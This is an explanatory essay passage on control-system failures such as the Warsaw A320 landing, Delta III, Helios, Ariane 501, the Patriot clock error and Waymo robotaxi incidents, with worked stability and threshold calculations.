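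Even a catch-all rule applies only when something triggers it. In October 2025, two MK30 drones struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other. According to flight data cited by FLYING, the first drone's last broadcast altitude was about 200 feet, as planned. The data don't show whether the drones failed to detect the crane or detected it and responded wrongly. If they failed to detect it, no obstacle rule could have helped, however general.

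### Acting on a false signal or ignoring a true one

The Amazon drones and probably the Mars lander acted on false signals, while Hakuto-R ignored true ones. As with the drone's leg switch, tightening a rule's conditions makes software less likely to act on a false signal but more likely to ignore a true one. An airliner accident in Warsaw shows how dangerous ignoring a true signal can be.

After touchdown, an Airbus A320 slows down using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. The spoilers are wing panels that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and the reversers redirect the engines' airflow forwards. Deploying spoilers or reversers in flight can be deadly. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. To prevent deployment in flight, the A320's software required evidence of a landing. It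 allowed the spoilers to deploy only if there was a load of about 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. It allowed the reversers to deploy only if the load was on both sides.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had been warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they flew faster than normal and banked the aircraft against an expected crosswind, but when they landed the wind was behind them. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the left gear carried no load, and the wheels did not meet the speed condition on a runway so wet that tyres could slide over the water. The spoilers and reversers therefore stayed locked, although the right wheels were already on the runway. The wheel brakes, which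 depended on the wheels' rotation, took about four seconds more to work. The aircraft left the runway at about 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The distances allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost. The aircraft covered 755 metres in nine seconds, or 84 metres per second. Slowing from that speed to 72 knots (37 metres per second) over the remaining 1,275 metres takes an average deceleration of

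(84² − 37²) / (2 × 1,275) ≈ 2.2 metres per second squared.

The same deceleration from the first touchdown would have stopped the aircraft in about 1,600 metres, with more than 400 metres of runway left. This estimate is optimistic, because an aircraft can't brake as hard when the wheels on only one side are touching the runway. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions after the wind-shear warning, and named the design of the braking logic as a contributing factor.

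A simple calculation shows how much evidence a landing rule should demand. Let p be the probability that the machine has landed, given its sensor readings. Let F be the loss from acting when it is still in the air, and M the loss from failing to act when it is on the ground. Acting is the better choice when the expected loss from waiting, p × M, exceeds the expected loss from acting, (1 − p) × F. This gives

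p > F / (F + M).

For the delivery drone over the garden, stopping the motors 20 metres up may be 999 times as bad as letting them run a little longer on the grass. If so, the program should be 99.9 per cent certain that the drone has landed before it stops them. On Mars, stopping the motors too early would destroy the lander, and stopping them too late might overturn it. If those outcomes are equally bad, the program needs to be only 50 per cent certain that the lander has touched down.

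The Mars lander's software also had little time to confirm a landing. A rule that requires n positive readings in a row, taken 10 milliseconds apart, rejects every false signal shorter than 10 × (n − 1) milliseconds, but may take 10 × n milliseconds to register a real landing.

| Readings in a row | Ignores all false signals shorter than | Longest delay after real contact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 ms | 20 ms |
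| 3 | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| 4 | 30 ms | 40 ms |
| 5 | 40 ms | 50 ms |

To ignore a false signal of 33 milliseconds, the program would have had to wait for five readings, which could use up the entire 50 milliseconds and leave no time for the engines to shut down. A better solution would have been to clear the stored signal before the lander reached 40 metres. Since no real touchdown can happen at 1,500 metres, the program could have discarded the false signal from the legs without adding any delay.

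The right threshold can also change during a single flight, but the A320's rule required the same load at cruising height as it did with one set of wheels on the runway. At cruising height, raising the ground spoilers and opening the reversers would endanger everyone on board. Once one set of wheels has touched down, raising the spoilers risks a hard landing on the other side, but each second of delay at Warsaw used up another 84 metres of runway.

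## How linear control laws fail outside the conditions they were designed for

Engineers choose the gain of a linear control law to suit a simplified model of the machine. The law has no threshold like the one that kept the A320's spoilers locked at Warsaw, and it can tolerate some mismatch with the model, as the delivery drone's height law did when the parcel was overweight. But if the real machine differs too much from the model, the law's corrections start to enlarge errors instead of shrinking them.

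### Linearisation

A broomstick balanced upright on a hand, which engineers call an inverted pendulum, is the standard example of a system that falls over without control. In *Respect the Unstable*, first given as a lecture in 1989, Stein (2003) recalls that the inverted pendulum became a laboratory exercise during the space race because a rocket has to balance on its exhaust in much the same way.

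Suppose that all the stick's mass is at the top, that its length is L, and that it leans at an angle θ from the vertical while the hand accelerates sideways at A. Its motion follows

L · θ″ = g · sin θ − A · cos θ

where θ″ is the angular acceleration and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For small angles measured in radians, sin θ is nearly θ and cos θ is nearly 1, so the equation becomes

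L · θ″ = g · θ − A.

This step, called linearisation, replaces the true equations with straight-line approximations that are accurate near one operating point, here the upright position. The table compares the two equations by the sideways acceleration the hand needs to stop the fall from speeding up.

| Lean | Linear equation | True equation |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.86 m/s² | 0.86 m/s² |
| 30° | 5.1 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
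| 60° | 10.3 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| 80° | 13.7 m/s² | 55.6 m/s² |

At 5 degrees the linear equation's error is too small to notice. At 80 degrees the equation gives a quarter of the acceleration needed, and at 90 degrees no sideways acceleration helps.

Without control, a stick's small lean soon grows in proportion to e<sup>pt</sup>, where t is time, p = √(g/L), g is gravitational acceleration and L is the stick's length. For a 2.45-metre stick, p is 2 per second and the lean doubles every 0.35 seconds. For a 30-centimetre stick, it doubles every 0.12 seconds, which is why short sticks are harder to balance.

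### A numerical model and its margins

A simpler model keeps only the growing part of this motion:

x′ = ax + bu, with u = −kx.

Here x is the deviation from the desired state, x′ is its rate of change and u is the command. The number a gives the rate at which a deviation grows without control, b is the control power (how strongly a unit of command acts on the machine), and k is the gain. Let a = 2, as for the 2.45-metre stick, b = 1 and k = 4. Putting the control law into the first equation gives

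x′ = (a − bk)x = (2 − 4)x = −2x.

The closed-loop rate, a − bk, is −2. Because the rate is negative, deviations shrink, to 14 per cent of their size in one second. As the control power falls below what the designer assumed, the rate rises towards zero and then becomes positive, at which point deviations grow.

| Control power b | Closed-loop rate | Deviation after 5 s, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
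| 1 (as designed) | −2 | 0.00005 |
| 0.75 | −1 | 0.007 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | +0.4 | 7.4 |

The controller loses stability when b falls to half its design value or when the instability a doubles to 4. The distances from the design values to these limits are its stability margins. Within these margins the machine becomes sluggish but still recovers, so measuring recovery times would give a warning, but checking only whether the machine eventually settles would not.

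Margins calculated for one parameter at a time can overstate how much error a controller will tolerate. A 40 per cent rise in a is well inside its margin, and so is a 30 per cent fall in b, but together they give 2.8 − 0.7 × 4 = 0, and the system is no longer stable. The loss of the X-43A, an unpiloted hypersonic research aircraft, in 2001 followed a similar pattern. According to NASA, the aircraft began to roll back and forth after its release, a control surface broke under the load, and range safety destroyed it 48.6 seconds into the flight. The investigators found errors in the models of the fin actuators and the aerodynamics, and could reproduce the failure only by simulating all of the errors together.

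A higher gain widens both margins but narrows a third, the amount of delay the system can tolerate. Sensors, computers and actuators take time to work, so the command acting on the machine at any moment is based on a slightly earlier deviation.

| Gain k | Loss of control power before instability | Delay before instability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.38 s |
| 4 | 50% | 0.30 s |
| 10 | 80% | 0.14 s |
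| 20 | 90% | 0.07 s |

The designer therefore has to decide whether the design assumptions are more likely to be wrong about the strength of the controls or about their speed.

### Vibration and the Delta III rocket

Engineers usually model a machine as rigid, but every real structure vibrates at certain frequencies. The sensors pick up this vibration along with the motion the controller is meant to correct, so the controller reacts to both. Pushing against the motion of a vibration weakens it. But a 4-hertz vibration reverses direction every eighth of a second, so a push that arrives an eighth of a second late goes with the motion and strengthens it. The same delay hardly matters for a swing that takes ten seconds.

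Boeing's Delta III rocket failed on its first flight, on 26 August 1998, because of a 4-hertz vibration. The final findings, which Boeing (1998) announced that October, trace the vibration to three solid-fuel boosters that ignite in the air, which rocked in unison. This rocking increasingly affected the whole rocket as the boosters lit on the ground burned their fuel and grew lighter, and it became significant 40 to 50 seconds into the flight.

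The designers had identified 56 patterns of roll vibration. Flight data from the older Delta II showed that the pattern that was strongest at lift-off stayed strongest throughout the first phase of flight. They wrongly assumed that the Delta III would behave the same way, so they did not design its control system to handle the 4-hertz pattern, which was weak at lift-off.

The controller swivelled the booster nozzles to correct the roll, and each movement used hydraulic fluid. When the fluid ran out, the nozzles stuck. About 72 seconds after lift-off, the rocket flew through wind shear, yawed by 25 to 35 degrees and began to break up, and its automatic destruct system fired.

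In an interim announcement in September, Boeing (1998) reported that the oscillation smoothed out once the nozzles stopped moving. This is the best evidence that the controller was sustaining the oscillation it was meant to stop. The investigators' stability analysis also predicted the failure, so the designers could have found the danger before launch with the available mathematics if they had included the vibration. Boeing corrected the fault by changing the software.

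### Saturation, rate limits and wind-up

The linear equations place no limit on the command. Suppose the actuator in the numerical model can deliver at most 1 unit in either direction. With k = 4, the actuator saturates at a deviation of 0.25. At a deviation of 0.4, the control law commands −1.6 but the actuator delivers only −1, so the deviation shrinks at 0.2 per second instead of 0.8. The effective gain is then 2.5 instead of 4. It falls further as the deviation grows, and a large enough deviation takes the machine out of its recoverable set.

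Stein concludes that any controller with limited actuators can stabilise an unstable machine only locally, so some disturbance will always be too large for it to correct. Analysing the linear equations can't reveal this, because they don't include the actuators' limits.

Actuators also have a top speed. Suppose a control surface can turn at no more than 40 degrees per second. Swinging it 5 degrees each way once a second takes a peak speed of 31 degrees per second, which is within the limit. Swinging it 10 degrees each way at the same rate takes 63, so the surface falls behind the command. This lag acts as a delay, which grows with the size of the swing. A larger oscillation therefore makes the loop less stable, which makes the oscillation larger still.

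Stein simulated the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, with a limit on how fast its actuators could move. After small commands, the simulated aircraft overshot and then settled. Once commands were large enough to reach the rate limit, a slight further increase made it diverge. Saab lost a prototype of its JAS 39 Gripen fighter on landing in February 1989, and another Gripen in August 1993 after engineers had redesigned the control laws. Stein attributes both accidents to unstable oscillations with saturated actuators.

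Integrator wind-up occurs when the integral term, which adds up past errors, keeps growing while an actuator is saturated. Suppose the delivery drone's motors can supply 30 newtons of extra thrust, and its height law adds 10 newtons for every second the drone spends one metre too low, on top of the 20 newtons from the proportional term. A customer grabs the parcel and holds the drone one metre below its setpoint for ten seconds. The motors reach their limit after one second, but the integral term grows to 100 newtons by the end. When the customer lets go, the drone shoots up and passes its setpoint with the motors still at full thrust. The integral term shrinks only while the drone is above the setpoint. Clearing 100 newtons would take, for example, five seconds at two metres too high.

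The usual remedy is to freeze the integral term while the actuator is saturated, or to cap it, which adds another parameter to choose.

### Gain scheduling and the X-31

The force on an aircraft's control surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so at half the speed the same deflection produces a quarter of the force. A single fixed gain cannot suit both speeds. Gain scheduling solves this by adjusting the gains according to a measured condition, such as airspeed, lowering them as the aircraft speeds up.

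The controller's stability now depends on the airspeed reading. Suppose the model's gain of 4 is right for the current speed, and the schedule sets the gain in inverse proportion to the square of the measured speed. If the reading is more than 41 per cent too high, the gain drops below 2 and deviations grow. If the reading is 30 per cent too low, the gain rises to 8.2, and the delay the loop can tolerate falls from 0.30 to 0.17 seconds.

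The X-31 was an experimental jet that the United States and Germany built to test extreme manoeuvres. The first of the two aircraft had made 292 flights, according to NASA's *X-31 Enhanced Fighter Maneuverability Demonstrator*, when it crashed on 19 January 1995 near the end of a 43-minute mission in California. Levine's *X-31's loss* describes how ice formed on the tube in the nose that measured airspeed and caused false readings, which led the flight control computers to reconfigure the aircraft for lower speeds. The aircraft suddenly began to oscillate about all axes, then pitched up until its nose was at 90 degrees to the airflow. The pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, ejected. The investigation board blamed the ice and the "misconfiguration of the flight control system" that followed, Aviation Week reported in *Pitot tube icing caused X-31 crash*. Gains meant for a slower aircraft would be expected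 to cause oscillation.

The airspeed tube had recently replaced a heated one. The new tube had no heater because researchers flying in the desert thought heating unnecessary, a NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1995). Simulations had already shown that ice in the system could lead to loss of control in some circumstances. The mission rules banned flight in cloud or rain but did not specifically ban flight in icing conditions. Wind-tunnel tests after the crash showed that the new tube iced up more easily than the old one.

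Lang noticed odd readings and switched on the heater, and a ground controller then told him that the switch did nothing. Control room staff had seen that the airspeed did not fit the altitude, but they did not tell the whole room. Levine quotes the chief engineer, John Bosworth, as saying that the pilot could have selected a different control mode, which could have saved the aircraft. The tube had no backup, although the air data electronics did.

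### Limits on what better design can achieve

A computer can calculate optimal gains. The best-known method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, assumes that the machine is linear and that random disturbances follow a bell curve. It minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. A filter estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements, and a control law acts on the estimate.

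If the controller could measure the whole state directly, the optimal law would be guaranteed to stay stable for any control power above half the assumed value. The numerical model lies exactly on this boundary, since k = 4 is the gain that stabilises it with the least control effort. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) proved that no stability margin is guaranteed once the controller relies on the filter.

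The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, of which the controller measures one. Let m be the true control power divided by the assumed one, q the weight that the designer puts on errors, and σ the strength of the disturbances. Stability requires

m < 1 + 1/(d · f), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

With q and σ both at 60, d and f are both 10, so the loop becomes unstable if the actuators are 1 per cent stronger than assumed. Larger values of q and σ bring this margin arbitrarily close to zero, and even the smallest values leave a margin of just over 6 per cent. The margin is small because the filter contains a model of the machine that includes the assumed actuator strength. When the real actuators are stronger, the filter's estimate is wrong, and the controller acts on it.

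Doyle's result shows that an LQG controller can be optimal and still brittle, so engineers have to check the margins of each design. Such a controller may work very well at the assumed plant gain and be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1 times that value (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2010). As a remedy, Doyle suggested designing the filter as though the machine had extra noise. The filter then relies less on its model of the machine but is somewhat less accurate.

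Bode's integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, sets a limit that applies to every linear controller, however its designer arrived at it. Let S be the sensitivity, which compares the effect of a disturbance with feedback to its effect without. Where S is below 1, feedback reduces the disturbance, and where S is above 1 feedback amplifies it. For a single feedback loop with an unstable machine,

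∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π · Σ Re(p)

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity and the sum covers all the unstable rates p. (The formula assumes that the loop's response fades quickly enough at high frequencies. Every physical loop meets this condition, but the bare numerical model, with its instantaneous actuator, does not.) For a stable machine the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies costs an equal deterioration at others. For an unstable machine the deterioration is always larger. Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

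In principle, a designer could spread the amplification thinly over an endless range of high frequencies. In practice, as Stein points out, nobody knows how the hardware behaves above a certain frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, Ω. All the amplification has to fit below it. If the designer spreads it evenly, the lowest possible level is

S = e<sup>πp/Ω</sup>.

Stein puts the available bandwidth of a person balancing a stick at about 2 hertz, or 12.6 radians per second. The formula then gives a sensitivity of 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for 30 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. At a sensitivity of 12, an error of about 8 per cent in the loop's response can destabilise it. A longer stick or faster reactions would make the loop more tolerant of error, but a cleverer control law would not.

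Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable rate. The X-29 broke this rule because its unstable rate at some speeds was 6 per second, equivalent to balancing a stick about a foot long, while its bending structure and its computers limited the bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Several teams worked on the control laws with automated design tools, and they agreed only late in the project that the limit was real. The best design could tolerate a lag of about 35 degrees of a cycle, but the military standard required 45. The aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without an accident. A system with small margins can therefore operate without failing, but it has little room for error in its design assumptions.

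### What robust control achieved

Robust control, developed largely in the 1980s, accounts for model errors during design. The designer specifies a set of possible machines, for example all those with control power within 40 per cent of the nominal value, and then looks for a single controller that stabilises every machine in the set.

The numerical model shows how such a proof works. With k = 4, the loop's response to a signal at frequency ω has the size

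4 / √(ω² + 4).

The response peaks at 2, at frequency zero. By the small-gain theorem, the loop stays stable for any error whose relative size at each frequency is below the reciprocal of the response, which is one half at the peak. This limit matches the earlier finding that the controller fails when control power falls by half, but the theorem also covers errors that vary with frequency, such as vibrations. At 20 radians per second (about 3 hertz) the response is only 0.2, so the loop can tolerate an unmodelled vibration five times as strong as the modelled effect of the controls. With k = 10 it could tolerate one only about twice as strong.

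Two families of methods build on this idea. H-infinity design searches for the controller with the lowest peak. Structured-singular-value analysis handles several errors at once, so it can find dangerous combinations like the 40 per cent rise in a and 30 per cent fall in b. Engineers can use these tools to prove margins they would otherwise have to assume.

The proof for a robust controller holds only for the set of machines it was designed to cover, and Bode's integral still applies to all of them. If the Delta III's designers had used a robust controller but left the 4-hertz vibration out of that set, as they left it out of the actual control design, the rocket could still have been lost even though the proof was valid.

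### When the machine changes shape or weight

NASA's Helios was a remotely piloted flying wing, 75 metres across and so flexible that its tips curved upwards in flight. A solar-powered version reached a record altitude of 96,863 feet (29,500 metres) in 2001. For an overnight flight, the engineers hung a 236-kilogram fuel cell under the middle of the wing and a 75-kilogram hydrogen tank near each tip. Budget and schedule cuts had forced them to reuse the same airframe. The aircraft's weight rose by almost half, and most of the load now hung at three points.

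On 26 June 2003, half an hour after taking off from the Hawaiian island of Kauai, Helios met turbulence and its wingtips rose to about 12 metres above their unbent position. The nose began to pitch up and down. Each cycle took eight or nine seconds, and the swings roughly doubled in size with each one until Helios dived and reached about two and a half times its maximum design speed. The airflow tore the skin and solar cells off the wing, and the aircraft fell into the Pacific.

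Noll, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Investigation of the Helios Prototype Aircraft Mishap*, explain how the wing's changing shape altered the way the aircraft responded to its controller. As the wingtips rise, more of the mass moves away from the pitch axis, which makes the aircraft harder to pitch. Over the range of shapes in that flight, this resistance to pitching grew fivefold, while the aerodynamic forces that oppose it grew much more slowly. If the elevators, the hinged flaps along the trailing edge, had kept the same leverage, a given deflection would have pitched the aircraft only a fifth as quickly. In the numerical model, losing half the control power is already too much, though that model is a single equation and Helios was far more complicated.

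The control law made things worse in two ways. It responded to the bent wing by raising the elevators, which reduced lift. But the elevators on the outer 12 metres of each side were fixed, so most of the lost lift was in the middle, and the tips stayed up. One of the board's analysts also found that the feedback signals from pitch rate and airspeed cancelled each other out while the wing was strongly bent, leaving only the integral of the pitch rate to command the elevators. Once the oscillation was growing, the cap on the airspeed integrator and the top of the pitch-rate sensor's range limited the elevator command.

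The investigators recalculated the elevator commands from the recorded sensor data, and the results matched the actual commands throughout the final minute and a half, which showed that the software had no bug. The board therefore ruled out the flight control system as the cause of the instability, but concluded that the system had failed to stabilise the aircraft outside its envelope.

Before the flight, the engineers had predicted that Helios would become unstable in pitch if its wingtips rose more than about 9 metres. They accepted this because neither past flights nor their calculations suggested that the wing would stay bent that far. Noll and colleagues attribute the misjudgement to linear methods that treated the problem in separate parts, even though structure, airflow, propulsion and control all affected one another. Helios had handled flawlessly on a test flight on 7 June, but in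 unusually smooth air. The team then raised the pitch gains by about 40 per cent. Engineers had also made it possible to schedule the gains with airspeed, but such a schedule does not account for the shape of the wing.

Wrong figures for weight and balance also led to the loss of a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force. It crashed shortly after take-off in California on 6 April 2026, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gives the cause as "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", which the company corrected in software. The autopilot handles basic flying and is separate from the "AI pilot" that chooses manoeuvres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). Trimble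 (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, describes the autopilot as non-linear, so the crash is not evidence against linear control laws in particular, but it shows that non-linear autopilots can also depend on correct figures for the aircraft.

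## How the world comes to differ from the assumptions

The new loads on Helios are an example of drift, which is any change, slow or sudden, that makes an assumption false after the software is written. Drift takes five main forms, and each needs a different check.

| Form of drift | Example | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse in a new setting | Ariane 5 flew with a navigation unit designed for Ariane 4 | Running the real unit through the new rocket's trajectory |
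| Slow accumulation of error | The clock error of a Patriot missile battery grew for 100 hours | Testing the system for as long as its users ran it |
| Change to the machine or its software | A software release changed how robotaxis predicted other road users | Repeating old tests on the new release |
| Change in the surroundings | A power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco | Simulating the failure of many lights at once |
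| Deliberate interference | Someone transmits false satellite navigation signals to a drone | Paying skilled attackers to try it first |

### Reuse in a new setting: Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight, Flight 501, on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the rocket veered off course, broke up and destroyed itself. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

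The rocket measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. It carried two, one active and one on standby, which had identical hardware and software.

Before launch, each unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This alignment function assumes that the rocket is standing still, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let controllers restart the countdown quickly if they stopped it in its last few seconds. Otherwise they would have needed a normal realignment, which took at least 45 minutes, and might have missed a short launch window. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need it, but the project kept it so that both rockets would use common software.

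The failure then unfolded as follows:

1. The alignment function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4.
2. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value became too large for the 16-bit integer into which the program converted it. Such an integer can't exceed 32,767.
3. The failed conversion raised an exception (an error signal inside the program), and the standby unit's computer shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
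4. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

The function would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

The developers knew that conversions of this kind could fail. Their analysis found seven variables at risk, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a maximum workload target of 80 per cent, and because they reasoned that these variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose trajectory could not bring the value to the limit in the first 40 seconds. The source code contained no reference to this reasoning. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification,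 so a reviewer comparing the unit with its specification could not see that the new trajectory conflicted with the developers' reasoning.

The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because a healthy spare can take over. But both units had the same design error, so the rule shut down two physically sound units, a common-mode failure. The board thought the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. Stopping the alignment function at lift-off, protecting the variable, or keeping the processors running would each probably have saved the flight.

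The supplier tested the unit in conditions harsher than it would meet on Ariane 5, but never with the rocket's new countdown and trajectory. A test bench can't reproduce a rocket's acceleration, but engineers can feed simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable rotates it. The board found that such a test, run with the new countdown and trajectory, would have exposed the fault.

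The other opportunity was the closed-loop simulation of the whole flight, in which a simulated rocket responds to the commands of the real flight computer. The project first planned to feed artificial signals to the real inertial units in this simulation. In 1992 it decided to use software models of the units instead, and the models did not reproduce the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the recorded trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

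The board made 14 recommendations. Several address the direct causes:

- Switch off the alignment function after lift-off, and run no software in flight that the flight does not need.
- Include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.
- Test the complete system in a closed loop with as much real equipment as possible.
- Never let a sensor stop sending its best available data.

*The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, from the European Space Agency, calls for engineers to identify every implicit assumption the code makes about values supplied by equipment, and to check each one against the equipment's restrictions on use. The board wanted outside reviewers to judge the substance of the arguments, not just confirm that the checks were done. It also wanted engineers to presume software faulty until accepted methods show that it is correct, the reverse of what the Ariane programme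 had presumed.

### Slow accumulation of error: the Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriot air defence missiles was protecting the area but never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), attributes the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

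Once the radar detected a missile, the software predicted where it would appear next and processed only signals from that area, called the range gate. Like the altitude filter on the Hakuto-R lander, the range gate excluded correct measurements when the prediction was wrong.

The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel deduced the stored value: Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, puts it at 0.1 × (1 − 2<sup>−20</sup>). Each tick of the clock therefore lost

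0.1 × 2<sup>−20</sup> ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2<sup>−20</sup> ≈ 0.343 seconds.

At Mach 5, which GAO gives as 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), a Scud travels about 575 metres in that time. GAO's own figure is 687 metres, which implies a speed of 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate at 1,676 m/s | Shift according to GAO |
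|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.027 s | 46 m | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.069 s | 115 m | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.165 s | 276 m | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.343 s | 575 m | 687 m |

The rounding error was harmless until programmers improved only part of the program. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the program converts both times in the same way, their errors almost cancel. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres. Skeel found that programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles had added a more accurate conversion routine but had not called it everywhere it was needed. The program then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full error of a third of a second.

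The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf it stayed in one place and ran for days. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. The shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 per cent after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to calculate this time, though they did correct the software.

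The Army released the corrected Patriot software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, rebooting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. An endurance test before deployment could have revealed the problem, and the Army later ran one.

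The clock error explains why the battery did not engage the Scud. An interceptor might have missed anyway, and Skeel mentions serious doubts about the Patriot's ability to hit Scuds at all.

### Change to the machine or its software

A change to one part of a program can make another part's assumptions false, as Amazon's lidar update apparently did for its drones' landing rule. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described a similar case to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in December 2025. Its cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

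According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature had existed before, but this behaviour appeared only with the new release. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars, though it had already updated all of them between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Testing each new release on the same large set of simulated school-bus encounters might have caught the error, if the simulated buses were realistic enough to trigger the wrong prediction.

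The violations continued after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026 and queried a remote agent about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 update worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed it.

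### Change in the surroundings: robotaxis

A power cut on 20 December 2025 darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent and waits for the answer before proceeding.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed, so some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops involved dark lights, and more than 96 per cent of the 1,593 ended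 with the car driving on by itself.

The confirmation system worked only if few cars needed help at once. In a hypothetical example, if the agents can answer 60 requests a minute and 50 arrive, every car gets a prompt answer. If 70 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, even when the cars read every traffic light correctly. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request waits five minutes for an answer.

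Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the company had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. Its fleet had grown quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 cars with software from before November 2024, and the school-bus recall a year later covered 3,067. The checks had worked during smaller power cuts, but a simulation of the whole fleet in a citywide outage, with a realistic number of agents, would probably have revealed the bottleneck.

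The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but a small share of failures had serious effects. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo's cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software was apparently not at fault, and blamed an "operational management failure". He is right that the bottleneck was in operations, but the rule that made a car wait in the road for an answer was part of the car's design. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to solve if the system treats each car as independent.

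Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

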